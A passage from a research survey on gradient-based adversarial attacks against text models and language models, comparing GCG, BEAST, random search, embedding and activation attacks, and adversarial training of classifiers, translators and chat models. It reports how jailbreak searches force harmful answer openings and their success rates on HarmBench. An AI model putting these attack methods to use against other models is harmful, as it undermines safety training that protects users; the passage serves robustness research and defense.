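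The estimate is also least reliable for long steps. In the earlier example with two-number embeddings, the best-ranked flip backfired because its step was long and the loss curved. Doubling a step's length doubles the predicted fall in loss but roughly quadruples the error from curvature. *Faster-GCG* (2024) cites this distance-dependent error as a reason gradient shortlists can leave out better swaps.

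The same problem exists in small models, but depth probably makes it worse. The estimate would be exact in a network with a single linear layer. A large language model has dozens of layers, and each applies a nonlinear function to the output of the one before. Swapping a token also changes how much weight the model gives to the surrounding tokens, so the actual effect can differ greatly from the estimate from the gradient at the old token.

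The size of the vocabulary adds to the difficulty. HotFlip chose among about 70 characters, while a language model may have tens of thousands to a few hundred thousand tokens. When gradients are used to rank that many tokens, many reach the top only because their effect happened to be overestimated.

### What a noisy ranking is worth

A rough calculation shows how much an attacker loses when the gradient's ranking of token swaps gets noisier. A 20-token prompt for LLaMA-2 allows about 640,000 single-token swaps. Suppose their true effects follow a bell curve and the gradient's estimates have some correlation with them. The attacker can take the top-ranked swap untested, test 512 random swaps and keep the best, or test 512 swaps drawn from the top-ranked 0.8% and keep the best. GCG does roughly the last of these, using the gradient to make a shortlist and the exact loss to choose from it.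 The table gives the expected improvement from each option in standard deviations. The best of all 640,000 swaps would score about 4.8.

| Choice of swap | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.2 | Correlation 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked swap, untested | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.9 |
| Best of 512 random swaps | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Best of 512 shortlisted swaps | 3.3 | 3.5 | 4.1 |

With a correlation of 0.6, the shortlist improves on random testing by more than one standard deviation. With a correlation of 0.1, it adds 0.3 standard deviations, and nearly all of the total improvement comes from the exact tests. An attacker who trusts the ranking without testing does worse than random testing in all three columns. These numbers are only illustrative, because real swap effects won't follow a bell curve exactly.

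### Gradient ranks in Gemma 2 2B

Cardoso and colleagues tested the ranking in Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers. They searched for short texts that strongly activate one internal feature. A feature here is a direction in the model's activations, found by a separate network (a sparse autoencoder), that tends to respond to one kind of input. The search problem is the same as in an attack, but the goal isn't to make the model misbehave, so its safety training plays no part.

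An experiment on 50 features reused prompts from earlier GCG runs and tested new swaps drawn from the 1,024 tokens with the best gradient estimates. Swaps that raised the feature's activation came almost equally often from every part of this list, but the top ranks accounted for a disproportionate share of the total improvement because a few of their tokens gave very large gains. These occasional large gains are valuable to GCG because it keeps only the best candidate in each batch.

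Even the last token on that list ranks in the top 1% of Gemma's vocabulary. When the researchers drew tokens from the whole vocabulary, they found more improvements among those with better gradient ranks, so the gradient does separate good regions of the vocabulary from bad ones. They also tried tokens to which Gemma assigned high probability at the given position. Many of the improvements among these had middling gradient ranks, and some ranked at the very bottom. Those at the bottom were mostly punctuation and formatting tokens, which the gradient estimate seems to undervalue systematically, so a shortlist based on it would always leave them out.

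The researchers also compared GCG with BEAST, a beam search that uses no gradients. BEAST builds text token by token from the model's own predictions and keeps the best partial texts at each step (128 in this test). Each method ran for about 80 seconds per feature, on 486 features from six layers. GCG reached the higher activation on 56.4% of the features, or about 274, where an even match would be 243, so its lead is probably real but small.

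GCG did best on features in the early layers, while BEAST was slightly ahead in the last ones. This is consistent with gradients becoming less useful with depth, because the gradient for a late feature has to pass through more layers. But late features may also differ in other ways that suit BEAST, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of depth.

GCG and BEAST tended to fail on different features. ADAPT, the researchers' own method, starts with a beam search and then mixes gradient-ranked swaps with swaps that the model suggests. It beat GCG on 70.4% of features and BEAST on 84.0%. Evidently, the gradient-ranked swaps include some improvements that the model's suggestions don't, and vice versa.

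GCG's results also depend on chance. When Cardoso and colleagues ran it several times from the same starting prompt on harder features, the final activations typically differed by 20% of the highest activation known from ordinary text. A single failed run is therefore weak evidence that no better text exists.

### Adversarial inputs that gradient attacks missed

Measuring how often a search fails when a solution exists requires test cases with known solutions. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, built such cases for GPT-2 by brute force. They took passages from Wikipedia, put many token sequences in front of each, and recorded which token GPT-2 produced next. For short sequences they tried every possibility, and for longer ones they tried a random million.

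After "Barack", for example, GPT-2 almost always produces "Obama". But if "Barack" comes after "The first name [", it will probably produce a closing bracket. The researchers kept the texts that allowed only a few continuations and made the rarest one the target. An attack succeeded if it found any sequence that produced the target. They set the difficulty so that a target had a probability of about one in a million, and the attacker controlled between 2 and 20 tokens.

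The table shows the share of cases that two gradient-based attacks solved, GBDA and ARCA (a more general successor to HotFlip). Some tests gave the attacks more tokens than the known solution needed.

| Tokens allowed, compared with the known solution | ARCA | GBDA |
|---|---|---|
| The same number | 11.1% | 3.1% |
| Twice as many | 14.6% | 6.2% |
| Five times as many | 25.8% | 8.8% |
| Ten times as many | 30.6% | 9.5% |

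ARCA, a gradient attack, missed almost nine in ten of the solutions, and with ten times as many tokens it still failed on most cases. Robustness in GPT-2 can't explain these failures, because brute force had already found a working input for every case. If one sequence in a million works, a million random draws have about a 63% chance of finding one. A million runs takes far more compute, so the comparison isn't equal, but a gradient attack can fall far short of what plain sampling can find.

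Both attacks predate GCG and were designed for easier tasks than controlling a token at a distance. GCG came from small changes to an earlier gradient attack, so the low pass rates in 2023 were partly due to poor search.

### Gradient and random search with equal computing

In *TROPT*, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026) ran the most direct comparison. They gave 14 search methods the same task and loss, and limited each to roughly the compute of one original GCG run. The task was to make a fixed opening of a harmful answer as probable as possible on four open models with 8 to 26 billion parameters. Each method ran on 15 requests with three random seeds per model. The researchers ranked the methods by the lowest loss they reached and averaged the ranks. By their statistical test, average ranks more than 1.48 apart differ significantly.

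| Method | Uses gradients | Average rank (of 14) |
|---|---|---|
| PAL | Yes | about 3 |
| MAC | Yes | about 3.5 |
| GCG | Yes | about 4.5 |
| RAL | No | about 5 |

PAL and MAC are variants of GCG. RAL is PAL with the gradient replaced by random numbers, so it tests random swaps and keeps the best. It did about as well as GCG and was the strongest black-box method in the comparison.

The gradient still helps. Comparing PAL with RAL isolates its effect, and PAL's average rank was about two places better, which is more than the threshold. But PAL also beat GCG by about 1.5 ranks, and those two differ only in small details of how they sample candidates. The gradient therefore improved the average rank only slightly more than a minor change to the search did. Average ranks give only the order of the methods, so the differences in loss could be large or small.

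HotFlip came last, significantly behind every other method. GBDA was also in the lower part of the ranking, although it had beaten TextFooler and BERT-Attack on BERT. White-box access alone evidently doesn't make an attack strong. The order was similar when Ben-Tov and Sharif ranked the methods by how harmful the models' actual answers were (a rank correlation of 0.90), and when they attacked four embedding models used for search (0.94). Some of the beam-search methods stopped on their own after using less than a tenth of the allowed compute, so their low ranks may understate how strong they are.

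RAL counts as black-box, but it needs the model's full output probabilities to compute the loss. An attacker who sees only the generated text couldn't run it in this form.

RAL is also much stronger than the random baselines in some other studies. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) compare GCG with an attack that draws ten new random tokens on every try. They allow this attack many more tries than GCG because each one takes less compute, but it starts over every time, even after a promising result. RAL keeps its best text so far and changes it further, which probably explains much of its strength.

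*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) also compares attacks by the computing they use, but its attacks work in very different ways. One is GCG, another is PAIR, in which a second language model rewrites the request after each refusal, and the third applies ready-made templates. The table shows the average computing per prompt, in trillions of operations, at which half the attacks on Qwen2.5 models had succeeded.

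| Attack | 0.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 20.0 | 173.7 | 399.7 |
| PAIR | 15.5 | 33.9 | 38.9 |
| Templates | 8.2 | 13.4 | 22.8 |

On the largest model, GCG needed about ten times as much computing as PAIR and almost 18 times as much as the templates. The computing it needed also grew fastest with model size. Much of that growth occurs because larger models take more computing to run, and GCG runs the target model 128 times per step to test candidates.

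These figures are weak evidence about the value of gradients, however, because every attack stopped after ten steps at most, whereas GCG normally runs for about 500. By the study's formula for computation, one GCG step on the 7-billion-parameter model takes roughly 180 trillion operations. Half the attacks had therefore succeeded after an average of about two steps, before the gradient could have contributed much. Calculating the gradient also takes only about 2% of the computation used to optimise the prompt, and testing candidates takes the rest. The study does show that an attacker with little computing power does better with black-box attacks that reuse human or machine-written wording than with a token-by-token search.

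Neither study shows how gradient search compares with language models trained by reinforcement learning to write attacks. Ben-Tov and Sharif left such models out, and PAIR uses an ordinary chat model without further training.

### Approximate gradients

If an attacker uses the gradient only to shortlist candidates, an approximate one might be enough. Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*. They replaced the backward pass with a linear formula that estimates the gradient from the activations in one of the model's middle layers, which the forward pass already computes. Fitting the formula requires real gradients, so the attacker still needs white-box access.

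The experiments used predicted gradients both in GCG and in attacks that change the embeddings directly. The table shows success rates on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. The embedding attack takes ten steps along the gradient and can move the embeddings only a limited distance.

| Attack and gradient | Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token swaps (GCG), exact | 5.0% | 49.4% | 17.2% |
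| Token swaps (GCG), predicted | 4.4% | 50.9% | 19.4% |
| Embedding changes, exact | 35.6% | 72.1% | 49.3% |
| Embedding changes, predicted | 3.9% | 18.7% | 15.4% |

Prediction made the token attack 1.5 to 3 times as fast and made no clear difference to its success rate. Both versions choose among the candidates by their exact loss, so a bad suggestion wastes only one test. The embedding attack follows the gradient without this check, and Ciosek and colleagues suggest that the errors accumulate from step to step.

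A search over tokens therefore doesn't need exact gradients. It is less clear from this experiment whether it needs gradients at all, because Ciosek and colleagues did not run a search that picks candidates at random and tests them exactly, as RAL does. Their random baseline adds one random string of tokens to each request without searching. It succeeded on 5.9% of requests for Qwen2.5-3B and 8.1% for Llama-2-7B, so the search clearly matters, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the predicted gradient from that of the exact tests.

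### Changing embeddings and activations directly

White-box access also lets an attacker change the model's internal activations directly instead of changing tokens. The attacker can then take small steps and recompute the gradient after each one, as in an attack on an image. A black-box attacker can't do this through a text interface.

The embedding attack in the table, which uses exact gradients, succeeded 23 to 32 percentage points more often than GCG. It also took about two seconds or less per prompt, compared with roughly five to ten for GCG. The gap in success rates would probably be smaller if GCG had run longer, since a full run can take half an hour. The success rates also come from somewhat different sets of requests, because the embedding test excluded those that the model answered without any attack.

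Carlini and colleagues found it much easier to attack Vicuna, a chat model with some safety training, through images than through text. When they added up to 30 tokens of text, the ARCA attack made Vicuna produce a chosen toxic phrase in at most 8% of cases. They then attacked MiniGPT-4, which feeds images into Vicuna as embeddings, by changing the pixels of an image, and succeeded every time. They set no limit on the changes to the image, but small ones were enough. The failures with text may mean that Vicuna really resists such attacks, or that ARCA was too weak to find text that works. The researchers ran their brute-force test only on GPT-2, so it can't settle this for Vicuna.

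Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, measured how much control an attacker loses by having to use tokens. His attacker has to make a model continue a text with a particular sequence of random tokens. In the activation attack, the attacker adds any numbers at all to the activations of the first $a$ tokens, just after the embedding layer, and improves them over 300 gradient steps. The longest sequence that the attacker can force in half of all attempts follows a simple rule:

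$$t_{\max} = \kappa a$$

Here $\kappa$ is the number of output tokens that the attacker controls per input token. It was about 24 for Pythia-70M, a small language model, and about 128 for a version with 1.4 billion parameters. In the larger model, an attacker could therefore control a long paragraph of output through the activations of a single token.

For comparison, Fort attacked Pythia-70M by replacing tokens, trying every token in the vocabulary at each position in turn and keeping the one with the lowest loss. This attack needed about eight input tokens to force one output token (0.12 output tokens per input token). The activation attack controlled about 200 times as many output tokens per position.

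Errors in the gradient can't explain this gap, because the token attack computed every loss exactly. It also used far more compute. The token attack needed about 12 attack tokens to force a single output token, which means around 600,000 runs of the model with a vocabulary of 50,304. The activation attack's 300 gradient steps took about as much compute as 900 runs.

Fort's explanation is that an attacker has far fewer options when choosing a token than when changing its activations. Choosing one of 50,304 tokens amounts to about 16 bits. The activations of one token in Pythia-70M are 512 numbers of 16 bits each, or 8,192 bits. The token attack needed about 8 bits of input to control one bit of output, and the activation attack needed about 22. The token attack was 2.6 times as efficient per bit, but it was weaker overall because it had about 500 times fewer bits to work with.

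The factor of 200 comes from one very small model and depends on the details of the test. Fort's token search was greedy, so a better one might need fewer than eight tokens. He also put no limit on the size of the activation changes, while researchers who attack embeddings often do. But the direction of the result agrees with the other experiments. Requiring attackers to write real tokens protects a model considerably, but not against attackers who can reach the embeddings, for example because the model's weights are public.

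Embedding perturbations don't work against a chatbot that accepts only text. They are more useful to a model's developers, who have the weights and can generate perturbations with little enough compute to use them in training.

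## Training classifiers and translation models on white-box examples

An inner adversary has to generate new examples throughout training. Developers can do this efficiently with gradients because they have their model's parameters. Ebrahimi and colleagues used this method to retrain the news classifier and the translation systems they had attacked, and in both cases the retrained models resisted white-box attacks much better. It is less clear how well such models resist attacks that differ from the one used in training.

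### One training step

HotFlip's training loop takes 64 news items at a time. Each step goes as follows:

1. Run the model on the batch and compute the loss.
2. Run a backward pass to estimate the effect of every possible flip.
3. In each text, make the flips with the highest estimates, all at the same time. The number of flips is 20% of the number of characters, or 40 in a 200-character item.
4. Run the model on the clean and the altered texts, with the same correct labels, and adjust the parameters to lower the loss on both.

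The loop uses only flips, because an insertion or deletion shifts the rest of the word and so takes longer to score. The translation version makes one edit in every word, using flips, insertions, deletions and swaps in the proportions found in real spelling mistakes.

Making all the edits after one backward pass limits the added training time. Ebrahimi and colleagues report that adversarial training of their translation systems took about three times as long as normal training. A rough count of passes gives the same figure. An ordinary step takes one forward and one backward pass, while an adversarial step takes three such pairs, one to choose the edits, one to learn from the clean text and one to learn from the altered text. If the inner adversary instead made 40 flips one by one, with a new gradient each time, a step would take about 42 times as long as an ordinary one, or about 400 times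 as long with a beam search of width 10.

However, a one-shot attack produces weaker training examples because it ignores how its 40 flips affect one another. The model therefore learns from texts that are harder for it than texts with random typos, but probably far from the hardest the rules allow.

The clean texts in the last step also matter, because the translation systems had to be trained on both clean and adversarial texts to keep a good score on clean input. Some research on images had suggested training on adversarial examples alone.

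### The news classifier after training

Ebrahimi and colleagues compared HotFlip training with two alternatives. One added random character changes from their black-box attack, Key\*, to the training batches. The other perturbed the character embeddings along the gradient, within a size limit. They then attacked each model with HotFlip's flips, using beam search, on all 7,600 test items.

| Training | Error on clean text | HotFlip's success rate |
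|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 8.27% | 98.16% |
| Random character changes | 8.60% | 95.63% |
| Embedding perturbations | 8.03% | 87.43% |
| HotFlip | 7.65% | 69.32% |

Training on HotFlip examples lowered the attack's success rate by almost 29 percentage points, while training on random changes lowered it by less than three. HotFlip training also gave the lowest error on clean text, but the model misclassified only about 47 fewer news items than with ordinary training, and part of that difference could be chance.

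However, an attack that still succeeds on 69% of items is usable. Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute this success rate mainly to the difference between the attacks used in training and testing. The test attack uses beam search, so it can find combinations of flips that the one-shot attack never generated for training. This explanation is plausible, but they don't report how often the one-shot attack still fooled the trained model, which would have tested the explanation directly.

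The table also leaves out how much effort each attack took. An attack might need twice as many flips to fool a trained model and still count as a success. Since HotFlip was the only attack used in testing, we can't tell from the experiment whether HotFlip training also protects against random typos.

### Checking every allowed typo

When the set of allowed edits is small enough, researchers can test every combination and measure exactly how much a weak inner adversary misses. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues trained a small character-level network to label film-review sentences positive or negative (*Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, 2019). Their attacker could change up to three characters, each to one particular neighbour on the keyboard. This gives at most about 1.4 million altered versions of a sentence, and the researchers ran the model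 on all of them. The table gives accuracy in per cent. In the last column, a sentence counts as correct only if no allowed combination of typos changes the answer.

| Training | Clean text | Under HotFlip | Under every allowed typo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.8 | 36.5 | 10.3 |
| Random typos | 79.8 | 37.8 | 13.7 |
| HotFlip | 79.0 | 74.9 | 25.8 |
| Interval bounds | 74.2 | 73.1 | 73.1 |

Against HotFlip, the HotFlip-trained model looks almost as accurate as it does on clean text. But for about half of all sentences, HotFlip missed typos that change the model's prediction. Some were very simple, such as changing "seen" to "sern" in "you've seen them a million times", which flipped the prediction from negative to positive.

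HotFlip training still raised accuracy in the strictest test by 15.5 percentage points, compared with 3.4 for training on random typos. The 15.5-point gain holds against any attacker who follows the rules, with or without gradients, but it is much smaller than the 38.4 points that a test with HotFlip alone would show.

HotFlip misses fewer successful attacks when there are fewer possible edits. For a word-level model with at most about 5,000 synonym combinations per sentence, training on HotFlip examples gave a score of 76.8% against HotFlip and 74.6% against a search of every combination. Against the full search, training on random edits did nearly as well, at 71.6%, and ordinary training reached 69.8%. White-box examples therefore improved robustness less when there were few edits to choose from.

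For the model in the last row of the table, Huang and colleagues compute a range for each number inside the network that is sure to contain its value under every allowed edit. They train the model to give the right answer even for the worst outputs within these ranges. The ranges include values that no real text produces, so they overestimate the worst case, whereas HotFlip underestimates it when its search misses the most damaging edit. The overestimate makes it possible to guarantee that no allowed edit to a given text will change the model's answer, but it lowered accuracy on clean text by 5.6 points. The ranges also tend to widen with every layer, and the researchers tested the method only on shallow networks.

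### The translation systems after training

The translation experiments test more kinds of noise. Ebrahimi and colleagues trained one French-to-English system on gradient-chosen edits and another on random edits of the same four kinds, in the same proportions. They trained a third on a mixture of scrambled words, keyboard typos and recorded spelling mistakes. They trained a fourth, which they call an ensemble although it is a single model, on altered texts that came half from the white-box attack and half from scrambled words and recorded mistakes. The table shows BLEU scores, where higher is better.

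| Training | Clean | Real mistakes | Keyboard typos | Scrambled words | Random edits | White-box edits | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 37.54 | 19.17 | 12.12 | 4.75 | 6.85 | 5.36 | 14.30 |
| Random edits | 34.48 | 21.59 | 28.48 | 6.82 | 32.62 | 13.60 | 22.92 |
| White-box edits | 37.15 | 23.65 | 31.18 | 7.78 | 32.72 | 31.94 | 27.40 |
| Ensemble (half white-box) | 37.81 | 30.27 | 29.36 | 34.42 | 32.00 | 30.01 | 32.30 |
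| Scrambled, keyboard and real | 34.55 | 30.74 | 32.82 | 34.01 | 12.05 | 7.08 | 25.20 |

(The paper prints 15.95 as the average for ordinary training, but the six scores in that row average 14.30.)

White-box training raised the score under white-box edits from 5.36 to 31.94, while random-edit training raised it only to 13.60. Under random edits, the two systems scored almost the same, 32.72 and 32.62. The pattern was the same in German and Czech. In German, the white-box-trained system scored 26.51 under white-box edits and the random-trained system scored 10.79. Under random edits, they scored 27.38 and 27.35. Training on the harder white-box edits therefore worked as well against random edits as training on random edits did, but random-edit training worked much less well against white-box edits.

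The 13.60 is probably too low for a fair comparison, though. When Ebrahimi and colleagues tested the system trained on random noise, they first added that kind of noise to the test text and then let the white-box attack edit the result. For the ordinary, white-box and ensemble systems, the attack started from clean text. They considered this fair because each system worked on the kind of text it had trained on. But the random-trained system apparently had to translate text with two rounds of edits, while the white-box-trained system's text had only one. Some of the 18-point gap may come from the added random noise.

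The 31.94 may be too high because the white-box test used the same one-shot attack as the training, with one edit per word and the same mix of edits. The news classifier was tested against a stronger attack than the one used in training, and that attack succeeded on 69% of items. No comparable test exists for the translation systems. Ebrahimi and colleagues also didn't test the trained systems against their attacks on single chosen words, where gradients had helped the attacker most.

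After white-box training, gradient-chosen edits did hardly more damage than random ones (31.94 against 32.72). The system may have become robust to edits of this kind, or its gradients may no longer reveal the harmful edits that remain, which is known as gradient masking.

White-box training helped little with scrambled words, raising the score only from 4.75 to 7.78, while a system trained on scrambled words alone reached 36.10. Scrambling can move every letter in a word, but the white-box training examples had only one edit per word. The system trained on scrambled words, keyboard typos and real mistakes scored over 30 on all three but only 12.05 on random single edits, even though these look like milder versions of its training examples.

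Results on real mistakes were in between. Flips, insertions, deletions and swaps can produce about 70% of the mistakes in the French collection, and white-box training raised the score on them from 19.17 to 23.65. A system trained directly on such mistakes scored 33.23 on them, but only 26.35 on clean text.

The ensemble's average of 32.30 is the best in the study, 4.9 points above the white-box-trained system's. Scrambled words account for about 4.4 of those points. The ensemble did slightly worse than the white-box-trained system on keyboard typos, random edits and white-box edits, so its advantage comes from handling more kinds of damage rather than from handling each kind better.

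### Random sampling and search inside the loop

Ivgi and Berant tested whether training needs difficult examples or just many of them. They replaced at most a tenth of the words with synonyms and ran the test on three tasks: short film-review sentences (SST-2), long film reviews (IMDB) and yes/no questions about Wikipedia paragraphs (BoolQ).

Their search for damaging texts uses the model's scores but no gradients. It masks one word at a time to find a sensitive position and tries synonyms there. It keeps a list of all the partly altered texts, so it can return to an earlier one if a line of edits stops working, which a greedy search can't do. The researchers tried running the search once on a finished model and also at every training step, with up to 1,000 model runs per text.

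The table shows robust accuracy (accuracy after two strong synonym attacks) in per cent. The last column gives training time on IMDB as a multiple of ordinary training time. FreeLB, the only method here that uses gradients to make its examples, perturbs the word embeddings during training.

| Training examples | SST-2 | IMDB | BoolQ | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5 | 41.2 | 50.0 | 1 |
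| FreeLB | 82.1 | 62.5 | 55.8 | 1.8 |
| One random version of each text, added beforehand | 83.5 | 50.3 | 52.2 | 1.5 |
| Twelve random versions, added beforehand | 84.2 | 60.1 | 63.0 | 11.5 |
| One searched version, added beforehand | 84.6 | 54.3 | 62.3 | 60 |
| Worst of 1,000 random versions, at every step | 84.9 | 68.5 | 66.0 | 249 |
| Searched version, at every step | 85.3 | 78.9 | 68.7 | 271 |

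On every task, training on one text found by search helps more than training on one random text. But random texts take almost no compute to make, and on IMDB and BoolQ, training on twelve of them helps more than training on one searched text and takes much less time. Ivgi and Berant conclude that the common practice of attacking a finished model and retraining once is misguided.

Searching at every step gave the best results, and its advantage over random sampling was larger when the rules allowed more texts. An SST-2 sentence has about 28 permitted versions on average, so 1,000 random draws usually include most of them, and search added only 0.4 points. Search added 10.4 points on IMDB, where a review has more than $10^{64}$ permitted versions. Huang and colleagues also found that strong inner adversaries mattered more when there were more edits to choose from.

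FreeLB gained more on IMDB than any method that added examples beforehand, and it took 1.8 times as long as ordinary training. But on BoolQ, using twelve random texts beat it by seven points. The full search did much better than FreeLB on both tasks but took about 150 times as long on IMDB. The study shows that a strong inner adversary doesn't have to be white-box. But it didn't test one that uses gradients to pick real words, so it can't show whether gradients would find equally damaging texts faster than search does.

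Ivgi and Berant also tested each trained model against attacks it had not trained on. On IMDB, the model trained on texts found by search and the model trained on the worst of 1,000 random texts both kept 87.0% accuracy against a random attack. Against the search, the first kept 79.0% and the second 68.5%. Translation showed the same asymmetry, but here both models faced the test attack under the same conditions. The search-trained model also did better against TextFooler and a genetic algorithm.

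Training on difficult examples doesn't always help against easier attacks, even though all these attacks draw on the same list of permitted synonyms. A model retrained once on TextFooler's examples kept 67.7% accuracy against random sampling, compared with 73.1% for a model without adversarial training.

### Gradients for choosing the words

*Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (Yoo and Qi, 2021) uses gradients to make a synonym attack fast enough for training. The attack, A2T, is close to TextFooler, but it ranks words by the size of the loss gradient at each word's embedding instead of deleting them one by one. It then tries synonyms for the top-ranked words and checks their effect by running the model, without using the gradient to choose among them.

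TextFooler took 17,268 seconds to attack 1,000 film reviews, and 8,760 seconds when it ranked words by gradient instead of by deletion. A2T, which ranks words by gradient and uses a smaller model to check that the meaning stays the same, took 5,988 seconds. At about six seconds per review, this is still too slow to run between batches, so A2T generates new examples once per epoch (one pass through the training data), equal in number to 20% of the training set. More examples didn't reliably help. In a test on IMDB with shares from zero to 100%, 20% gave the most robust model.

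Yoo and Qi trained BERT this way and then attacked it with A2T and four other methods. Of these, BAE takes its replacements from a masked language model, PWWS takes synonyms from WordNet, and PSO is the particle swarm attack with HowNet. The table shows each attack's success rate in per cent, before and after training. The second column is for short film reviews.

| Attack | IMDB | Short reviews | Yelp | SNLI |
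|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2T | 42.9 → 12.7 | 20.9 → 13.2 | 25.4 → 11.5 | 53.3 → 15.6 |
| TextFooler | 85.0 → 66.0 | 91.6 → 90.6 | 55.9 → 57.9 | 97.5 → 92.2 |
| BAE | 60.5 → 46.7 | 52.6 → 51.5 | 37.8 → 34.4 | 76.7 → 75.9 |
| PWWS | 87.5 → 70.9 | 82.1 → 80.4 | 67.9 → 65.4 | 98.5 → 97.5 |
| PSO | 43.8 → 16.5 | 81.6 → 73.2 | 40.3 → 26.4 | 92.1 → 89.1 |

Training cut A2T's success rate by between 37% and 71%. The other attacks also succeeded less often against the trained model in all but one case, but outside IMDB the difference was often only one or two points. Even TextFooler, which finds synonyms the same way as A2T, succeeded on more than 90% of the short reviews. TextFooler's rules are looser, so it can produce texts that A2T never produced in training. Some of those texts differ in meaning from the original, and a good model should change its answer for them, so training may protect the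 model somewhat better than the table suggests.

The protection looks far stronger when the trained model is tested on adversarial examples made against another model. Yoo and Qi collected TextFooler examples that had fooled the ordinary IMDB model, and the trained model classified 94% of them correctly. But when they ran TextFooler on the trained model itself, the attack succeeded 66% of the time. The old examples cover only mistakes the ordinary model made, so they can miss other mistakes that a new attack would find in the trained model.

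Part of the improvement came from training on more varied text. Training on reviews translated into German and back, with no attack involved, lowered the A2T attack's success rate on IMDB from 42.9% to 33.1%. A2T training lowered it much further. On clean text, A2T training slightly raised BERT's accuracy on three of the four data sets, for example from 94.0% to 94.5% on IMDB. A variant that takes its replacements from a masked language model lowered accuracy on all four, by up to 2.4 points, probably because its replacements often change the meaning, so the altered text goes into training with the wrong label.

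### Gradient-chosen words in translation

Cheng, Jiang and Macherey (2019), in *Robust Neural Machine Translation with Doubly Adversarial Inputs*, applied white-box training to the Transformer, a newer kind of translation model that reads words and word fragments. In their main setting, they pick a quarter of the source words at random. For each, a language model proposes the ten most likely words in that position, and the method takes the one whose step in embedding space points most nearly in the direction of the gradient:

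$$x_i' = \arg\max_{x}\; \cos\big(e(x) - e(x_i),\; g_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is the original word, $e$ gives a word's embedding and $g_i$ is the gradient of the translation loss with respect to the original word's embedding. HotFlip's estimate also increases with the size of the change in embedding, but the cosine depends only on the direction of the change.

A translation system produces one word at a time, using the source sentence and the words that come before in the translation. During training it is normally given the correct preceding words, but at test time it uses its own, which may contain errors. Cheng and colleagues therefore also replace up to half of the preceding words during training, mostly those connected to the altered source words, and train the system to produce the right translation anyway. Generating the replacements for both the source and preceding words added at most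 20% to the running time.

The adversarially trained systems also translated unaltered text better. Chinese-to-English scores rose by an average of 2.25 BLEU points across the validation set and five test sets, and English-to-German scores rose by 1.0 to 1.6 points. On the Chinese validation set, the ordinary system scored 44.59 and the adversarially trained one 46.95. When the researchers replaced 15% of the words with similar ones, the scores fell to 35.71 and 39.89. The gap between them grew from 2.4 to 4.2 points, so more than half of the trained system's advantage on altered text was already present on unaltered text.

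These replacements were random words with similar embeddings, filtered for fluency, so the experiment is evidence that white-box training helps with a milder, random version of the same edit. It doesn't test the system against a white-box attack. With embedding perturbations, the same Transformer scored only 36.44 on the noisy text.

Gradient-chosen source words contributed little to the improvement on clean text. Training the language model alongside the translation system raised the validation score from 44.59 to 45.08, and altering the source words as well raised it to 45.23. Altering only the preceding target words gave 46.26, and altering both gave 46.95. A method that replaces source and target words at random reached 45.47, but it uses neither gradients nor a language model to choose the replacements. Cheng and colleagues didn't test random choices from their own lists of ten candidate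 words, which would have shown what the gradient adds.

### When harder examples protect against easier ones

Ebrahimi and colleagues argue that white-box examples are harder than other kinds of noise, so a model that learns to handle them will also handle weaker noise. The min-max formula supports this only for edits that the inner adversary is allowed to make.

The results above mostly fit this reading. White-box training did as well as random training against random French edits, and search-based training did as well as random training against random synonyms. The white-box translation system gained little protection against scrambled words, which fall outside the rules it trained under. But in practice, the attacks used during training don't find the edits that maximize the model's loss, so training on them may fail to prepare a model even for easier attacks of a similar kind.

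In a recent example, *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* compares training on one-step HotFlip edits with training on one-step random edits. Both methods penalize the model whenever an altered text scores higher than the original. The table shows the average number of steps each attack needed after training, so higher numbers mean a more robust model.

| Target | Training | Random edits | HotFlip | Masked-model edits |
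|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever | None | 63 | 16 | 34 |
| | Random edits | 161 | 20 | 39 |
| | HotFlip | 66 | 18 | 35 |
| Reranker | None | 122 | 62 | 88 |
| | Random edits | 270 | 106 | 115 |
| | HotFlip | 202 | 178 | 111 |
| Reward model | None | 98 | 94 | 49 |
| | Random edits | 256 | 176 | 71 |
| | HotFlip | 226 | 258 | 76 |

For the reranker and the reward model, each kind of training worked best against its own attack and also helped considerably against the other. For the retriever, HotFlip training gave almost no protection against random edits, and random-edit training worked slightly better than HotFlip training even against HotFlip. The researchers tuned the strength of each kind of training separately, so small differences mean little. Still, the retriever's results show that training on the harder attack can leave a model vulnerable to the easier one. This may be because HotFlip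 only replaces tokens, while the random edits also change single characters and move, duplicate or delete words.

Neither HotFlip training nor random-edit training protected the reranker against an attacker who adds an unrelated sentence without changing the existing words. The added sentence raised a relevant passage's score in 21.1% of cases without adversarial training, 21.8% after HotFlip training, and 23.0% after random-edit training. After training on inserted text, it did so in only 0.2% of cases.

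Training on one kind of character edit can also leave a model vulnerable to another kind. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) tests spam filters for text messages after training them on two attacks, one of which inserts characters. Protection carried over almost completely to five other attacks on characters and words, such as deleting or swapping letters, with a gap of at most 2.3 percentage points. The gap was 19.8 points for homoglyphs, which are characters from other alphabets that look the same as ordinary letters. The filter receives each homoglyph as a different symbol, which its training never covered.

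## Adversarial training of current language models, and which attacks it covers

One backward pass was enough to choose all the edits, so training a translation system on white-box examples took only about three times as long as ordinary training. Attacks on chat models are much slower. GCG, which uses gradients to shortlist tokens and then tests them, takes about 20 minutes on one A100 (a data-centre graphics card) to make a single adversarial prompt for a 7-billion-parameter model, as Mazeika, Phan and colleagues report in *HarmBench* (2024). At that rate, a training run of 500 updates with eight new prompts each would need over 1,300 GPU hours for the attacks alone. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) also identifies this token search as the step that limits adversarial training of language models.

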